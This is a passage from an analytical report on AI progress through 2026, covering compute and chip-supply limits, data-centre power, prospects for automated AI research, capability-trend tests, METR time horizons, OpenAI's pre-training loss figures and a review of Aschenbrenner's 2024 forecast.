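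Companies can still afford this. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If half goes to research and training, and a tenth of that half to final training runs, as in earlier years, OpenAI would have about $2.5 billion for final runs. Grok 4 cost around $500 million in July 2025. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $2.5 billion in late 2026 and $260 billion by mid-2030, five times OpenAI's entire compute budget for 2026. Epoch AI expects the trends to continue until 2030, which would require revenue or investment to grow at a similar pace.

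Chip production is growing more slowly than the leading companies' demand. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3-fold a year and Anthropic's 4-fold, and each dollar buys more computing power than it did the year before.

The leading companies' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. If those five increased their combined compute 3- to 4-fold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of the world's AI compute within about one and a half to four years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than chip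 production.

### Power and large sites

A very large training run is easiest on one site, and sites take time to build. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2, also in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 the site had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, used 946 megawatts for its computers and had cost $35.8 billion. By November it had grown to the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 35% of peak speed, that many chips could do about 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, nine times Grok 4's training compute. However, SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor.

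Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site then, the capacity of the largest site will have grown about 2.2-fold a year from November 2026, less than half the rate at which training compute has been growing. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so developers can't respond quickly to a shortage.

The electricity needed for training grows more slowly than compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes this to three changes over a decade: 12-fold better hardware efficiency, 8-fold savings from lower-precision arithmetic and 4-fold longer runs. Each year, these changes have together roughly halved the power needed for a given amount of training compute. Even so, the best sites can't get enough power from the grid. To supply its Colossus 2 data center quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just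 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but Epoch AI estimates that their length will approach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Rather than train for longer than that, a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Without the 1.5-fold yearly increase in run length, compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers added chips faster. Site size and chip supply therefore look likely to limit growth before the supply of text does.

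### Can automated research replace larger runs?

If training runs stop growing quickly, further progress will depend more on efficiency. AI systems already write code and run experiments at the leading companies, so they might find better methods faster than people have. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts considered this possibility. Some observers expect AI research to become fully automated and so accelerate sharply, while others see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

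The argument for acceleration is that better methods produce AI systems that are more capable of doing research, or more of them for the same compute, and these systems then find further methods. Economists describe the strength of this feedback loop with a number *r*, the returns to research, where each doubling of cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each round of research adds more to the research workforce than it required, and the loop slows down if *r* is below 1. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1, and Epoch AI stresses how uncertain they are.

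Many of these estimates assume that efficiency grew threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold, *r* roughly doubles, because a tenfold gain is 2.1 times as large as a threefold one on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 0.6 would become about 1.3, which is high enough for progress to accelerate.

Accounting for scale-dependent improvements would lower the estimate. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured gain came from applying a few inventions in ever larger training runs, so the estimates attribute to research some progress that needed more training compute. If larger runs produced half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, correcting for this would halve *r*, from 1.3 back to about 0.6. Even very capable researchers might then make slow progress if training runs stayed the same size.

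Anson Ho suggests that researchers might get around this limit by finding methods that bring large gains without larger runs, or by continuing to improve the data, for example by building better environments for reinforcement learning. Models improved considerably in 2025 while training compute for the best ones grew little, which supports the second possibility. Better data seems a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods, which would have needed larger runs to bring much benefit.

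Producing better data also takes compute. A model has to attempt the tasks in an environment many times before developers know whether the environment is useful, and most research compute already goes to experiments and data generation. Ho concludes that an acceleration driven by software alone is less likely than it first appeared, but gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version in which efficiency improves by five orders of magnitude in a year.

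Coordination may also slow automated research. In a July 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, the economist Phil Trammell argues that a company with millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide up problems and recombine the results. Some steps must wait for others, so having a thousand times as many researchers wouldn't make research a thousand times as fast.

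### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Direct evidence from companies is scarce. Epoch AI found that people working on Codex, OpenAI's programming software, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This suggests AI is making programmers more productive, but more code doesn't necessarily lead to more efficient models.

Google DeepMind has set two thresholds for how far its models can automate or accelerate AI research. It released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the model's risk assessments. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card lists both thresholds as not reached. FutureSearch judges that Google DeepMind is still well short of the levels that would trigger an alert, and gives about a 31% chance that the company will report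 crossing one before the end of 2027.

The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of these models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs without people.

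Both accounts can be true, because AI may contribute a great deal to new models and still fall short of the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating research. Conditions may also have changed in the weeks between the two accounts. But the November statement is an executive's judgement, and four releases in five weeks could reflect a decision to sell more versions of one design. Neither account separates better methods from larger training runs, so we can't tell from them how much efficiency AI researchers could add if compute stopped growing.

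## Have capabilities kept pace with the 2019 to 2023 trend?

Capabilities have improved at least as fast since GPT-4 as they did between GPT-2 and GPT-4, judging by METR's time horizon, the one measure that covers both periods well. The best models barely advanced in the year after GPT-4's release, but progress sped up during 2024. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that most of its gains up to late 2025 came from post-training, and that pre-training did not start contributing strongly again until 2026.

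### A slow year, then faster growth

GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, for about a year. Epoch AI reports that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year after GPT-4 and scored less than one point higher.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
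| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115 to 133 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118 to 131 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140 to 144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed point of the scale |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158 to 170 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 158 to 169 |

Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving GPT-5 a score of 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130. It recalculates the other scores as new results come in, so they can move by a point or two. The last two models in the table have the highest scores of any model released up to June 2026, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

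Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. A version of GPT-4 Turbo had the best score that month, at 127.3. Two years later, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 34 points higher, a gain of about 17 points a year.

The estimate that draws on many models is more reliable than a comparison of single models, because the early scores could be wrong by ten points or more. Comparing single models would suggest an even larger change, since the best score rose only 9 points in the two years before April 2024. Part of the change also reflects the size of GPT-4's lead. Other companies spent a year catching up, which made growth before the break look slow.

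### Testing whether the acceleration is real

A bend in a chart can be due to chance, so Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The team fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. A curve that bends only to match noise in past results will usually predict badly, so the team fitted each curve only to results up to a cutoff and checked its predictions for the next six months. They then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test.

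Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the test doesn't show whether progress has moved to a new steady rate or is still speeding up.

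The fourth measure comes from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

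The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming. A program can check answers in both subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

The date of the break also depends on the company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's scores show no break that year, but their growth rate roughly doubled in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and the trend at the frontier depended on which company was leading.

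According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly in late 2026 as a year earlier. Many observers attribute this break from the earlier trend to AI systems that help with the research. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, in which case further doublings would not necessarily follow.

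METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't settle the question for outsiders. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Time horizons become hard to measure

METR currently estimates that GPT-4 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 3.5 minutes. Its estimate for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, is nearly two hours, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is more than ten hours. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, this task length grew at least 170-fold in 35 months, doubling on average in less than five months. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4 it doubled every seven or eight months. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's series to October 2024 and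 estimates it at 40%.

The newest models are hard to place on this scale. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's review of public models in late 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, partly because METR's method needs many tasks near the length at which the model starts to fail.

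Suppose a test set has only ten tasks that take people about 16 hours each, and a model completes almost all the shorter tasks. If it completes five of the ten, its horizon is 16 hours. With a curve of typical steepness, completing seven would put the horizon at about 43 hours, and completing three would put it at about 6 hours. Two lucky or unlucky results can therefore change the estimate more than twofold. METR could add more long tasks, but it would have to find skilled people to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes.

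Scores on older benchmarks are already close to their ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, rose from 86.4% for GPT-4 to 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. Scores rose by more than 50 points from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and they can't do so again however much models improve.

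### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5. This measure is not close to a ceiling. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods draw on abilities that come from training a model to predict a very large body of text, which is one simple process. He proposes loss as a common measure that companies could use when they set safety limits.

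OpenAI tested each model on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7), about 0.91 for GPT-4 (about 2.5) and below 0.8 for the most recent models (2.2 or lower). These losses are much lower than typical figures for prose because code is more predictable.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The fit excluded an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Based on this fit, the loss fell by roughly 0.18 between GPT-4's release and November 2026, and almost two thirds of that fall came in the last nine months.

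The exact shape of the curve is open to doubt because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Loss is an average per token. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to guess, and the loss rises even if the model predicts the file equally well.

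If a new tokenizer encodes a file in 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.91 per token becomes 0.96, which would cancel more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 may be an artefact of it. This wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Another objection is that recent models train on more code than older ones, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on other text.

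Even if the fall is real, it may reflect delayed progress arriving all at once. The forum user gw (2026) says in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then apply two years of accumulated improvements and use the computing capacity it had built up. If this explanation is right, extending the steep line into 2027 would be a mistake. It seems at least as likely as a lasting sevenfold acceleration, particularly because the steep part covers less than a year.

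OpenAI plotted the loss against the date instead of training compute, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from more efficient methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes OpenAI had used compute, but takes the figures as good evidence that pre-training still works.

### Similar loss, very different ability

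The loss figures are more useful for separating pre-training from everything that follows it. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o and o3 as another pair with similar losses, but with capability scores of 127 and 149. The table adds Epoch AI's scores for the other two pairs.

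| Earlier model | Later model | Pre-training loss | Capability scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 | Little difference | 126 and 154 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | o3 | Roughly equal | 127 and 149 | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Similar | 137 and 159 | 21 |

GPT-4.5, which had a larger pre-training run than GPT-4 and no reasoning training, scored 11 points higher. The gains in the table are about two to two and a half times as large, and lower loss can explain little of them. Lorica attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The later models also write long chains of thought, so part of their advantage comes from using more compute for each answer.

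Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. That may understate the role of pre-training. A flat loss curve means that pre-trained models didn't get stronger, but they may still have become more efficient. If better methods let a company reach GPT-4's loss with a smaller model, that model is cheaper to run, so the company can afford more reinforcement learning and longer answers.

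Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a finished model capable. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned in its reply that limiting pre-training would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would give them time to find better training methods.

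How fast could models improve if their loss stopped falling? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), estimated this for open-weight models, which anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's pre-trained version on text newer than any of their training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Then he fitted a formula:

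ECI score = constant + *a* × loss + *b* × release date

The yearly gain among models with equal loss, coefficient *b*, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight score rose over the reasoning era. If the result applied to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov repeated the calculation with ordinary web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the result hardly changed. This weakens the objection to measuring loss on code, at least for open models. But he isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, or that it would hold if a cap forced companies to concentrate on post-training. Newer models also tend to have lower loss, so the two effects are difficult to separate with only 19 models. The 52% also includes every improvement that leaves the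 loss unchanged, such as longer answers, so it doesn't measure post-training alone.

The estimate is lower than OpenAI's record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would suggest, because developers of open models were lowering their models' loss during the period. Together, the two sources suggest that the balance between pre-training and post-training depends on what developers work on in a given year.

If pre-training sped up sevenfold in 2026, the capability indexes might have sped up as well, but neither the ECI nor METR's MCI shows the same speed-up. One possible explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to a METR research note of 5 December summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model's score depends on that skill as well as on its pre-training, and the two needn't improve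 at the same time. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027, which is still a year away. He expected training compute to grow by another 2 to 3 orders of magnitude and algorithmic efficiency by 1 to 3, with a best guess of about 5 orders of magnitude in total. He also expected further unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents that could work like a remote employee, and thought it plausible that models could do an AI researcher's job by then.

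| Part of the forecast | Record up to December 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 100 to 1,000 times GPT-4's | 24 times in July 2025, the largest known run | On course for the lower end |
| Efficiency 10 to 1,000 times GPT-4's | About 60 times, if it grew 3-fold a year | Within the range, but only an estimate |
| Chatbots become agents | Models complete software tasks that take people many hours | Largely correct for software |
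| A jump as large as GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Time horizon up more than 90-fold | Already reached on this measure |
| Models do an AI researcher's job | No public test settles it | Open |

The compute forecast is the easiest part to check. To reach 100 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2027, the compute used in the largest run would have to grow only 1.8-fold a year from Grok 4's level, well below the rate of recent years. To reach 1,000 times, it would have to grow about 4.6-fold a year. The main obstacle to checking the forecast is that companies have disclosed little about their 2026 runs.

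Algorithmic efficiency is harder to judge. If it improves 3-fold a year, it will gain 1.8 orders of magnitude between March 2023 and December 2026, close to the middle of Aschenbrenner's range. Adding the 1.4 orders of magnitude from Grok 4's compute gives a total of about 3.2, which is within his forecast of 3 to 6 but below his best guess. Higher estimates of the rate would bring the total closer to 5, but most of them include post-training gains, which he counts separately.

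Whether ability has grown as much since GPT-4 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4 depends on the measure. The time horizon grew about 90-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Another 90-fold increase from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would bring it to a little over five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed that less than three years after GPT-4. But equal ratios of task length may not be equal steps in ability, and nearly all the tasks are technical.

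The ECI has no score for GPT-2, so it can't be used to compare the full gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with the gain since. InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, scored 104.6, though that score is very uncertain, with an interval of 80 to 112. GPT-4 scored 21 points higher than InstructGPT, and the best models of mid-2026 scored about 35 points higher than GPT-4. Untuned GPT-3 would presumably have scored lower than InstructGPT. The scores therefore support a large gain after GPT-4 but don't establish that it was larger than the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

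Epoch AI also compared GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3, and found large improvements both times on the benchmarks people cared about in each period. It had to use different benchmarks for each jump, for the same reason that MMLU is no longer useful.

Aschenbrenner was partly wrong about how capabilities would improve. He expected growth in pre-training compute and efficiency to be the main driver, with unhobbling adding further gains. At OpenAI, most of the gain for nearly three years came from post-training and longer reasoning, while the pre-training loss hardly changed. He had identified those methods as important, but a forecaster who tracked only effective compute would have missed much of the progress.

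### Uneven ability

Testing the part of the forecast about doing a researcher's job requires whole pieces of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own daily research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

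GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although their ECI scores are roughly equal. The gap suggests that the ECI misses something that matters in ordinary research. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

These results come from one organisation's tasks and graders. Full marks required the work of a good employee, so a model that falls short can still be very useful. Models have also achieved things that few people could match. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids, and gw infers that it was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pre-training.

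Training may explain why the two findings differ. Developers can reward a model for millions of correct proofs or pieces of code because a program can check them, but no program can reliably judge whether a report leads with the right finding. Epoch AI's models also judged this poorly, preferring their own output to better work by people. A company that relied on such models to grade each other's research would risk rewarding worse work.
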